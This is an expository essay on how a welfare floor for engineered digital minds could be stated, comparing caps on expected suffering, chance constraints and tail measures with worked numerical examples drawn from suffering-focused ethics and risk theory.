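# Stating a welfare floor for engineered minds: expected suffering, probability limits and tail measures

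## What a welfare floor promises and what it has to measure

A welfare floor is a guarantee that limits how far, how often or with what probability newly created minds fall below a stated level of welfare. It is a term in a bargain between a growth-oriented party, which wants to create very large numbers of flourishing minds, and a suffering-focused party, which gives special or overriding weight to preventing suffering and worries about the minds for whom the plan goes wrong. If the suffering-focused party trusted the floor, it would have a reason to stop opposing the project, and the growth-oriented party could go ahead within the limit.

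Engineered minds would most likely be software, and there could be a great many of them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as the human population does in centuries. Such minds might also think thousands of times faster than people do, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Evolution shaped the range of human pleasure and pain, but an engineered mind might experience bliss or misery outside that range. Shulman and Bostrom focus mostly on how much good such minds could get out of few resources. A suffering-focused party will find the same possibilities somewhat alarming, because any flaw in a mind would be copied along with it.

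Two sides with conflicting values may both do better by bargaining than by fighting for control. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers two equally strong factions: deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Victory is worth 100 to either faction and defeat is worth 0, so a fight at even odds has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists instead removed the 60% of suffering wild animals that the ecologists care about least, each side might get about 60 for certain. Similarly, Tomasik has significant reservations about space settlement but would let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against future suffering. A welfare floor is one way to write down such a safeguard. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on trade between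 moral views, adds that a minority who care about digital minds could gain much for them even from an indifferent majority, provided that the majority had to give up little.

How much each party can ask for depends on what it expects to happen if the parties reach no agreement (its no-deal baseline). In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces, counting only suffering and leaving compromise aside. A party that believes this, and also expects to lose an open contest, has reason to accept a floor much less demanding than the one it would impose if it were in charge.

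The floor cannot be a promise of zero risk, because any physical system that runs minds could fail in a way its builders did not foresee or could not rule out. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, engineers tested car air bags in many crash scenarios, with dummies that represented infants and pregnant women, among others, but the bags still caused a considerable number of injuries in ordinary cars, most of them minor. The growth-oriented party can offer a limit on some measure of risk, and the parties have to agree on the measure.

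### What a suffering-focused party might believe

Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics describes a diverse, loosely bounded group of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. People who hold these views can disagree about what a welfare floor should limit.

The simplest position weighs suffering by its total. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) calls the strictest form classical negative utilitarianism. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the least total ill-being, and happiness counts for nothing. Milder forms give happiness some weight but still treat reducing suffering as generally more important. Because all suffering goes into one sum, enough mild suffering can be as bad as a case of torture.

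People who hold a view of lexical priority deny exactly that. On such a view, preventing one kind of bad outranks any amount of a lesser good or bad, much as the first letter of a word outranks all the later ones in the order of a dictionary. Mogensen gives an exact version, which sets the line on the welfare of whole lives. There is some level of lifetime welfare L, so low that for every population X and every group Y of people with good lives,

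X ≻ X + Y + [L]

where [L] is one person at level L and ≻ means "is morally better than". No number of good lives, however good, makes up for adding one tortured life. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He derives it from premises that many people find plausible, and the core of the derivation is short: enough lives that are slightly not worth living outweigh any group of good lives, and one tortured life is worse than any number of those slightly bad ones.

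*Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) discusses views on which extreme suffering takes precedence over mild suffering, and not necessarily over happiness. The practical worry behind many such views is scale. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem": in a very large civilisation, even a small minority in unrelenting agony might number trillions, and it is hard to say what could outweigh that.

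Other objections concern consent. Knutsson and Vinding hold that a victim's lack of consent matters morally, even when the victim is unable to form any judgement about it. They also cite the philosopher Ohlsson, who in 1979 proposed a categorical ban on gaining benefits for people with acceptable lives through someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. A ban on risks of harm is much harder to state than a ban on certain harms. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the observation that people may impose some risks on another person only if she consents and other risks without asking her. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives an example of each. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man violates his rights even if the gun does not go off. Someone who makes toast next door also imposes a risk of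 death on him, perhaps one in billions, through a kitchen fire, but does not violate his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a *prima facie* right against exposure to risk, which holds unless something overrides it, and calls the question of when something does the "exemption problem". Minds that do not exist yet cannot consent to anything, so a party that cares about consent needs some answer to the exemption problem before it can accept any floor.

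Lexical and consent-based views are easy to confuse. In Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and a few citizens walk away. Readers who sympathise with them may conclude that no amount of bliss compensates for such suffering. Mogensen thinks these readers are more likely reacting to the wrong that the citizens do to the child, and reports that his own reaction changes if he imagines the child suffering in a far-off country, for reasons unconnected with the city's happiness. When setting a floor, a party with a lexical view counts tortured lives however they come about, whereas a party with a consent-based view also asks who imposed the risk, on whom, and for whose benefit.

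### The threshold and three ways of counting

The threshold is the welfare level below which a mind counts as being in extreme suffering. It has to refer to the experience itself rather than the stimulus that causes it. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, argues that for human pain the line is better drawn by how bad the resulting state is than at some exact temperature of a scorching object, which is where critics of lexical views tend to picture it. The argument is stronger for engineered minds, because an input that causes agony in one design might cause no suffering in another.

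The parties must also decide what time span the floor covers. Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lifetimes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* reports that the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld sets the threshold at a certain intensity combined with a certain duration. A splendid life with one minute of agony could be far above a threshold for whole lives, even though that minute falls below a threshold for momentary experience.

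Once there is a threshold, we can measure at least three quantities in any one possible future. The victim count, K, is the number of minds below the threshold. The total depth, D, is the sum of those minds' distances below it. Total suffering, S, is the sum of every mind's suffering, weighted by intensity and duration, whether or not that mind is below the threshold. In a toy case that shows how the three differ, the threshold is −10 on a welfare scale where suffering begins below zero, and every state lasts one hour.

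| Minds in the future | K | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minds, at +5, −4, −12 and −30 | 2 | 22 | 46 |
| Four minds, at +5, −4, −12 and −60 | 2 | 52 | 76 |
| Four minds, at +5, −4, −12 and −30, and a million more at −4 | 2 | 22 | 4,000,046 |

Making the worst-off mind much worse off leaves K unchanged. Adding a million mildly unhappy minds leaves both K and D unchanged, though those minds would dominate S. Someone with a lexical view would want K and D to behave roughly this way, while someone who weighs suffering by its total would object.

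K is uncertain even when everyone knows which machines have failed, though it looks like the easiest of these quantities to measure. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or a further instance of the same one. If a million identical copies go through identical agony, K could be a million or one, so the agreement needs a rule for counting copies. The examples here count every running copy. It is also uncertain which minds can suffer that badly. Vinding compares a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being capable of the worst suffering, with a million larger ones at 51%. Other things equal, the small beings contain 100 million potential victims in expectation and the larger ones 510,000, so anyone who rounds 10% down to "no" and 51% up to "yes" will protect the wrong group. Vinding does not think that expected values should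 settle every such choice, since the probabilities may be poor guesses.

### Possible futures and the minds within them

K, D and S each describe a single future, but a floor has to cover all possible futures. It is easy to confuse two distributions here.

Smith's article takes a case from McCarthy in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person is harmed is about 63%. If the chemical instead harms either everyone or no one, each person's risk is the same, so individual risk doesn't distinguish the two cases. But the probability that anyone is harmed falls to one in a million, and any harm would affect all million people.

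A table can represent welfare across futures and minds, with a row for each possible future and a column for each mind. Each cell holds that mind's welfare in that future. The entries in a row form the distribution over minds, and each row has a probability. Calculating K, D or S for each row reduces it to one number, and those numbers with their probabilities form the distribution over futures.

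Economists use similar mathematics for the distribution of welfare across people and for uncertainty about which future will occur. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, a 2026 paper on the theory of risk, represents a risky policy by the payoff to each group in each state of the world. A planner first combines the groups' payoffs within each state, then weighs the states against one another. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), by contrast, the risk measure applies to the distribution of welfare across people, on the condition that only the distribution matters, not who ends up where in it. Both approaches are reasonable, but a phrase like "the worst 1%" could refer to the worst-off hundredth of minds in one future or to the worst hundredth of probability over all futures, and a promise about one does not cover the other.

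A well-known thought experiment in political philosophy can lead to the mix-up. John Harsanyi asked people to choose a social order as if they did not know their place in it, with a probability of landing in each position equal to the share of the population that holds it. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each chooser assumes a 20% chance of being one. This works when the make-up of the society is given. With a welfare floor, the make-up is itself uncertain, so we can't tell from a mind's overall chance of falling below the threshold whether minds would fall below it one at a time or all together.

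### Three limits and three designs

The candidate limits all apply to the distribution over futures. An expectation limit caps the probability-weighted average of K, D or S over all possible futures. A chance constraint caps the probability of a stated bad event, which in the any-mind version is that K is at least one. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) caps the average of K, D or S over the worst outcomes that make up a stated fraction of probability, such as the worst 1%. This fraction is called the tail fraction, β. An expectation limit on S naturally suits a party that weighs suffering by its total. The other positions do not fit any of the three limits as well, partly because philosophers dispute how lexical priority should extend to risk.

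It is best to compare the limits on cases that differ in only one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. A cautious person might prefer the first, to avoid the larger disaster, although it carries twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005). Those two options differ in both expected loss and the size of the disaster, but the three designs below differ only in their pattern of failure.

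Suppose the growth-oriented party wants to create a trillion (10¹²) minds and has three ways to build them. In design A, each mind fails independently, for example through random corruption of its own memory. Designs B and C have shared faults, single causes that put many minds below the threshold at once. In B, the shared fault might be a bad update that reaches one batch of a million minds. In C, it might be a hidden flaw in the code that every mind runs on.

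| Design | What can go wrong | Probability | Minds below the threshold if it happens | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each mind fails independently | 10⁻⁹ per mind | 1 per failure | 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 |
| B | A shared fault hits one batch | 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ × 10⁶ = 1,000 |
| C | A shared fault hits every mind | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 |

In design A, the expectation is a sum over 10¹² minds, each contributing 10⁻⁹ of a victim. In B and C, it is a sum over two kinds of future, one in which the fault occurs and one in which it does not and K is zero. Only these faults put minds below the threshold, and every victim falls equally far below it, so D is the same multiple of K in each design. The table gives no value for S because S would also include any milder suffering the other minds experience.

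## Limiting expected suffering

If Q stands for whichever quantity the parties choose to limit (K, D or S) and c for the cap, an expectation limit requires that

E[Q] = Σ p(ω) Q(ω) ≤ c

where the sum runs over the possible futures ω, p(ω) is the probability of each, and Q(ω) is the amount of the quantity in it. If Q is the victim count, c is a number of minds.

Expected victims are easy to add up. In the table of futures and minds, we could count the victims in each row and then average over the rows, or find each mind's probability of falling below the threshold and then add up the columns. Both are the same double sum in a different order, so

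E[K] = Σ P(mind i falls below the threshold)

where this sum runs over minds. The formula has no term for whether two minds fail together, and the same holds for D and S. This is why designs A, B and C all came to 1,000 expected victims. A cap of 1,000 or more admits all three designs and a lower cap excludes all three. A limit on E[S] could separate them only if they differed in how much milder suffering they caused.

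A cap on expected victims has a practical advantage for the growth-oriented party. It could allot 600 expected victims to one project and 400 to another, and the expected total would be 1,000 even if both projects ran on the same code. The parties would still have to decide whether the cap is a fixed number or a rate. A fixed cap of 1,000 allows an average risk of 10⁻⁹ per mind in a population of a trillion, but only 10⁻¹² in a population of 10¹⁵. If the cap is a rate per mind, the expected number of victims can grow with the population, which is what a suffering-focused party fears.

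### What each quantity protects

Suppose a billion minds each suffer 1 unit of mild discomfort, and a process would make 1,000 other minds each suffer a million units of torment. Either group's suffering adds 10⁹ units to S. If the growth-oriented party has reached its cap on E[S] and finds an easy way to relieve the discomfort, it could then run the process without exceeding the cap. A classical negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the change, since the total is the same. Someone with a lexical view would say that the floor had failed.

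A cap on E[K] or E[D] blocks this trade. With the threshold still at −10, the mildly uncomfortable minds are above it, so relieving them reduces neither K nor D. The tormented minds would add 1,000 to K and 999,990,000 to D.

Both quantities permit other trade-offs, though. A mind at −11 adds as much to K as a mind at −1,000,000, so the easiest way to meet a cap on E[K] is often to raise the minds just below the threshold above it and leave the worst-off minds where they are. D depends on depth, but a million minds one unit below the threshold add as much to it as one mind a million units below.

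The parties could also keep S and make its weights steeper. If they squared the intensity of each mind's suffering, a tormented mind in the example would count for 10¹² and a mildly uncomfortable one still for 1. Offsetting one mind in torment would then require relief for a trillion minds, the whole planned population. Vinding describes a similar view, in which suffering gets worse so steeply with intensity that one case of the worst suffering outweighs all the mild suffering that could physically exist. In theory, enough mild suffering could still be worse, but in a world of limited size the view works like a lexical one.

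### Heavy tails and the assumed maximum

A rare extreme state adds its probability times its size to expected suffering, E[S]. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁸ units of suffering therefore adds a million units. How much such states matter overall depends on whether probability falls faster than size grows.

The standard model for this question is the Pareto distribution. If X is the amount of suffering in a future, then

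P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ

where θ is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. Going ten times further out divides the probability of exceeding that size by 10^α. If α is 2, the probability falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in size, and the far tail adds little to the mean. If α is 1, each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the mean, and there is no last range. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before. The mean is therefore infinite exactly when α is 1 or less, a case that Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, call ultra heavy-tailed.

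Such distributions have been fitted to real losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the index from many fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both nuclear accidents and cyber risks, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Nobody has comparable data on the suffering of engineered minds. The figure for cyber risks is still a little worrying, because many of those losses presumably spread through shared software, much as a fault does in designs B and C.

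If S had an infinite mean, no design could meet any cap. Making a design a thousand times safer would not help, since a thousandth of infinity is still infinite. The usual response is that physical limits bound S. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) note in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a quantity with a finite maximum always has a finite mean. Total suffering cannot exceed what the available hardware could produce if it ran as many minds as possible, in the worst possible state, for as long as possible.

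But the mean now depends on the assumed maximum, H. If θ is 1 and every outcome above H counts as H, the mean is 1 + (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or 1 + ln H when α is 1.

| Tail index α | Mean if H = 10¹² | Mean if H = 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 million | 2.0 billion |

The assumed maximum hardly affects the mean when the tail index is 2. But with an index of 0.5, assuming a maximum a million times higher makes the mean a thousand times higher, without any new evidence about how minds fail.

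Deaths in war show the same effect on a smaller scale. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 and estimated an index of about 0.63, which would imply an infinite mean. Because no war can kill more people than there are, they took the world population of 7.2 billion as the maximum and scaled past deaths to that population. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on this scale, the mean came to 36.9 million, about twice the plain average of the records. Raising the maximum to 9 billion raised the mean to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb consider their conclusions safe as long as the maximum keeps the same order of magnitude, which is a reasonable condition for human populations. Nobody knows the maximum for engineered minds to within an order of magnitude. With the same index, a maximum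 a million times higher would multiply the mean by about 170.

More data is unlikely to settle whether suffering has an upper limit. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), a study of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, explains that a tail with a remote end and a tail with no end look the same in practically any sample, because they differ only near the maximum. Insurers can sometimes tell them apart, because policy limits and building values cap losses at levels that large claims reach. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a statistical test for such a cap. Applying the test to a welfare floor would require data on the catastrophes that the floor is supposed to prevent.

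The mean also depends on how the maximum is applied. For an index of 0.5 and a maximum of 10¹², counting every larger outcome as 10¹² gives a mean of about 2 million. Deleting the larger outcomes and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 1 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a third method, a smooth transformation of the data, and their formula gives about 1.8 million for the same index and maximum. Chen and colleagues report that in their experience the results of such corrections vary greatly with the method. An agreement that caps E[S] therefore has to specify the maximum and the method as well as the cap, or the parties will calculate different values.

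The problem is much smaller for K, because K cannot exceed the number of minds in the plan, and the growth-oriented party chooses that number. The maxima of D and S also depend on how bad an engineered mind's experience can get, which nobody knows.

### Whether the worst futures dominate

Even when the mean is finite, most of it might come from a small fraction of futures. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann measures this concentration by the share of E[S] that comes from the worst futures. He suggests that they might count as dominant if the worst 1% accounted for more than half of E[S], or the worst 5% for more than 80%.

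Baumann also uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He applies it to suffering across possible futures instead of income across people. He suggests that a coefficient of at least 0.75 might count as domination by the worst cases; the coefficient he gives for global income is 0.61 to 0.68. For a lognormal distribution, which results from multiplying many independent factors, the coefficient depends on the spread σ. For a Pareto distribution, it is 1/(2α − 1). The table lists the coefficients from Baumann's formulas and the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1% of futures under each distribution.

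| Distribution of S | Gini coefficient | Share of E[S] from the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |

The Gini coefficient and the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1% of futures can disagree. The lognormal distribution with σ = 2 and the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 have almost the same Gini coefficient, but the worst 1% accounts for more than half of expected suffering only under the Pareto distribution. The share is more useful for a welfare floor because it directly measures how much of the expectation comes from futures that are hard to study.

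Baumann thinks it plausible to model future suffering as a product of many factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value. This would make it lognormal, but he leaves the size of its spread, σ, open. One argument for a large spread is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. Baumann replies that deaths in war also span many orders of magnitude. He would give a significant fraction of resources to preventing the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

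In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding adds that even a very uneven distribution need not make a few sources of suffering dominant. In the United States, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of all income in 2019, and the top 20% received roughly half. Wealth is more concentrated. The top 1% held 35% of it in 2007, but those people number in the millions and made their money in many industries. Word frequencies are more uneven still. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. Even so, 135 separate ways for minds to end up in torment would be a lot to guard against.

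Baumann's and Vinding's views are compatible. Baumann asks how much of the expected suffering is in the worst futures, and Vinding asks how many different causes lead to it. Even if the worst 1% of futures accounted for most of the expected suffering, those futures could have many causes, so the growth-oriented party could not safely meet a limit on E[S] by ruling out one notorious scenario.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous suffering

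Many philosophers think expected value is a poor guide when a probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

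According to Beckstead and Thomas, any theory of such choices has one of three uncomfortable features. A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory holds that, at some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The third kind of theory denies that A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C.

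They point out that the same puzzle arises for suffering. Ten years of torment with probability 0.999 seem worse than one year for certain, a hundred years with probability 0.999² seem worse again, and so on. On a reckless theory, one should therefore accept a year of certain torment to avoid a chance below 10⁻²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. A limit on E[S] leads to similar verdicts if S has no maximum, or an extremely high one. A design that was certain to torment 1,000 minds might meet the limit, while a design that would probably harm no one might exceed it because of one far-fetched scenario.

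One response is that there is a limit to how bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, because additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A floor that assumed such a limit would also give the parties little reason to prevent a catastrophe near the limit from growing, since making it vastly larger would add almost nothing to its badness.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless verdict. "Fanaticism" here is the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. Wilkinson defends this without assuming that expected value is the right guide, partly by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. For example, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate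 of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

The stronger part of Wilkinson's argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose that some long shot never beats a certain gain of v, however large its prize. If the long shot does beat some smaller certain gain, then multiplying all the stakes by the same factor can reverse the ranking, even though the choice has the same structure. If it beats no certain gain at all, then there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

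Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about distant galaxies. If badness had a limit, for instance, a floor might permit a new risk of torment here just because a great deal of torment had already occurred elsewhere.

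These are good arguments against simple ways of avoiding recklessness, but recklessness has problems too. Suppose a gamble produces 2ⁿ units of suffering with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite although every result is finite. Judged by its expectation, the gamble is worse than every one of its possible results, which makes little sense. (A Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less has the same property.) Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given some weak assumptions, reckless people must care more about any chance of an infinite payoff than about any finite payoff. Under a cap on E[S], no design would then comply unless the parties could rule out infinite suffering altogether.

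#### Ignoring very small probabilities

The parties might agree to treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back at least to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Suppose they ignore anything less likely than one in a million. Design A is almost certain to have about 1,000 victims, but if the parties apply the rule to each mind, they will calculate zero expected victims, because each mind's risk is only 10⁻⁹.

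Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, which they call tail discounting but do not endorse. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small fraction of probability at each end, except to break ties. If that fraction is one in a million, design A still has about 1,000 expected victims and design B about 999. Design C has none, because its only bad future has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The rule does separate the designs, but suffering-focused parties are unlikely to accept it, because it ignores the possibility that design C could torment a trillion minds at once.

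A probability cut-off also creates a bad incentive. A builder who lowered a catastrophe's probability from slightly above one in a million to slightly below it would be allowed to make the catastrophe any size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay *Non-Negligible* points out that any particular cut-off also looks arbitrary. It argues that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, so the total risk may be well above a cut-off even if each route is below it. With 1,000 independent routes, each with a probability of one in two million, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 2,000.

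Capping E[K] avoids much of this trouble without a cut-off. In a plan for a trillion minds, a scenario with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can add at most a billionth of a victim to E[K]. This protection requires the plan's size to be fixed. If a runaway process could copy minds without limit, K would have no useful maximum either.

### Expected extreme suffering in a lexical view

Vinding thinks expected values are useful even to someone who gives lexical priority to extreme suffering. In the earlier comparison of a billion small beings with a million larger ones, he takes the higher expected number of victims among the small beings as a reason to help them first. Once the lexical view has settled which kind of suffering has priority, the expectation indicates where most of it is likely to be.

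For a welfare floor, E[K], the expected number of minds below the threshold, should therefore include uncertainty about whether the minds can suffer and how much. If a design has a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and each mind would fall below the threshold with probability 10⁻⁶ if it is capable, each mind of that design adds 10⁻⁷ to the expected count. The growth-oriented party could not exclude these minds from the calculation by arguing that they probably feel very little.

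By the same reasoning, a cap on E[K] still partly permits the trade it was meant to block. Vinding notes that extreme suffering can be invisible from outside, as when a patient who looks unconscious is awake and in agony during an operation. Likewise, a mind that seems mildly uncomfortable might be in torment. If each of the billion minds with 1 unit of apparent discomfort has a one-in-a-million chance of being below the threshold, the expected number of victims among them is 1,000, as many as in the group in obvious torment. Relieving the billion would then lower E[K] and free allowance under the cap, and a party with a lexical view would have its own reason to want them relieved.

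Some people could reach a similar position without holding a lexical theory. On a view Vinding calls "lexicality in expectation", the expected amount of extreme suffering in the future is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. People who believe this could in practice accept a cap on E[D] instead of E[S], even if they thought enough mild suffering could in principle outweigh torment.

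Vinding would supplement expected values with rules of thumb that are less sensitive to miscalculation. If the billion small beings in his example are all alike, probably either all of them are capable of the worst suffering or none are. The expected figure of 100 million potential victims then matches neither case, and a mistake about one kind of mind would apply to every copy of it.

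## Limiting the probability that any mind falls below the threshold

An expectation limit can hold on average even if some futures go terribly wrong. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls it "generally ridiculous" to treat constraints this way, since nobody would be satisfied with a building that is safe only on average. A suffering-focused party may feel the same about a welfare floor and ask for a high probability that no mind falls below the threshold at all. This is the any-mind version of a chance constraint:

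P(K ≥ 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest probability of failure that the parties accept. If ε is 10⁻³, futures without a single victim must make up at least 99.9% of the probability.

Chance constraints come from the heating-oil business. In the 1950s, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds helped Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule production and storage for unpredictable winters, work they described in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper generalized the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) explains that the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which made it far too malevolent. The company wanted to meet all demand, but a cold enough winter could exceed its resources, and it had already run short several times. The planners therefore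 wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". Whenever the company did run short, extraordinary measures outside its control eased the crisis. Minds in torment might have no such help, so a welfare floor that allows occasional breaches needs more care than an oil schedule.

### Each mind, any mind, or more than k minds

It is easy to confuse the any-mind cap with a cap on each mind's own risk, which requires that

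P(mind i falls below the threshold) ≤ p for every mind i.

A cap on each mind's probability of falling below the threshold gives each mind the same protection however many others exist. It does not limit how many minds face this risk, or how likely they are to fall below the threshold together.

Whether a design meets a per-mind cap can also depend on what people know in advance. If the shared fault in design B hits a random batch of a million minds, each of the trillion minds has a risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁶/10¹² = 10⁻⁹, the same as in designs A and C. If everyone knows which batch is exposed, each mind in it has a risk of 10⁻³ and the others have none. A per-mind cap of 10⁻⁹ would then rule out design B, although the expected number of victims is still 1,000.

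The parties could also cap the probability that more than k minds fall below the threshold:

P(K > k) ≤ ε

The any-mind cap is the case where k is zero. In Charnes and colleagues' terms, a per-mind cap is a set of individual chance constraints and the any-mind cap is a joint one. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studied limits on the joint probability of several conditions. Such a limit normally requires all the conditions to hold at once. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) allows other logical combinations. A distribution network, for example, may need to meet only some of its customers' demands. A floor that tolerates up to k victims has this more general form.

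Rockafellar notes that individual constraints can control some risks more tightly than others, and suggests that mixing individual and joint constraints may be appropriate. A floor could cap the risk to each mind, so that no mind bears an outsized risk, and also cap the probability of a large K.

### How the limit scales with population

Suppose that each of N minds falls below the threshold independently with probability p. Each mind stays above it with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

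P(K ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability that any mind falls below the threshold stays within ε only if p is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N), which is very close to ε/N when ε is small. For a trillion minds and a cap of 10⁻³, p can be at most about 10⁻¹⁵, a million times lower than in design A.

| Minds (N) | Probability of any victim if p = 10⁻⁹ | Highest p that meets a cap of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | about 10⁻⁹ |
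| 10⁹ | 63% | about 10⁻¹² |
| 10¹² | almost 100% | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | almost 100% | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

If a party accepts a fixed cap on the probability that any mind falls below the threshold and wants to create more minds, it must reduce the risk to each one roughly in proportion to the number it creates, at least if the minds fail independently.

How hard it is to lower p, the probability that a given mind falls below the threshold, depends on how likely large shocks are. Suppose that each mind has a safety margin and falls below the threshold if a random shock exceeds it. If the probability of a shock larger than m is e^(−m), lowering p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ requires a margin 1.67 times as large. If shocks follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, it requires a margin 1,000 times as large. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained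 Optimization*, study the same question for services such as power distribution and ambulances. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, the tails of the individual sources of uncertainty mainly determine how fast the lowest possible cost rises as ε, the allowed probability of failure, approaches zero.

### The union bound and a shared risk budget

The formula for independent failures is no use when minds share faults. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, needs no assumption about how failures are related. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. If each event is one mind falling below the threshold, the sum is the expected number of victims, so

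P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K]

A cap of 0.001 expected victims guarantees that the probability of any mind falling below the threshold is at most 10⁻³, but capping that probability at 10⁻³ can allow far more expected victims. If a trillion minds fail independently and just meet the probability cap, the expected number of victims is about 0.001. If they all fail together with probability 10⁻³, they still meet the cap, but the expected number is a billion, about a trillion times higher.

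The union bound also lets the parties divide a total risk budget among settlements (separate places that run minds). If the probability that settlement j has a victim is at most εⱼ, and these shares add up to no more than ε, the whole plan meets the any-mind cap. With a total budget of 10⁻³, for example, a thousand settlements could each receive 10⁻⁶. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe equal shares as the simplest solution, because choosing the best shares together with the rest of the plan seems to make the problem intractable. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, note that shares fixed in advance are often too cautious, since the best division may change as a system evolves. Their method chooses the shares and the control rule together,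 using approximations that standard software can handle, and they test it on a path-planning problem.

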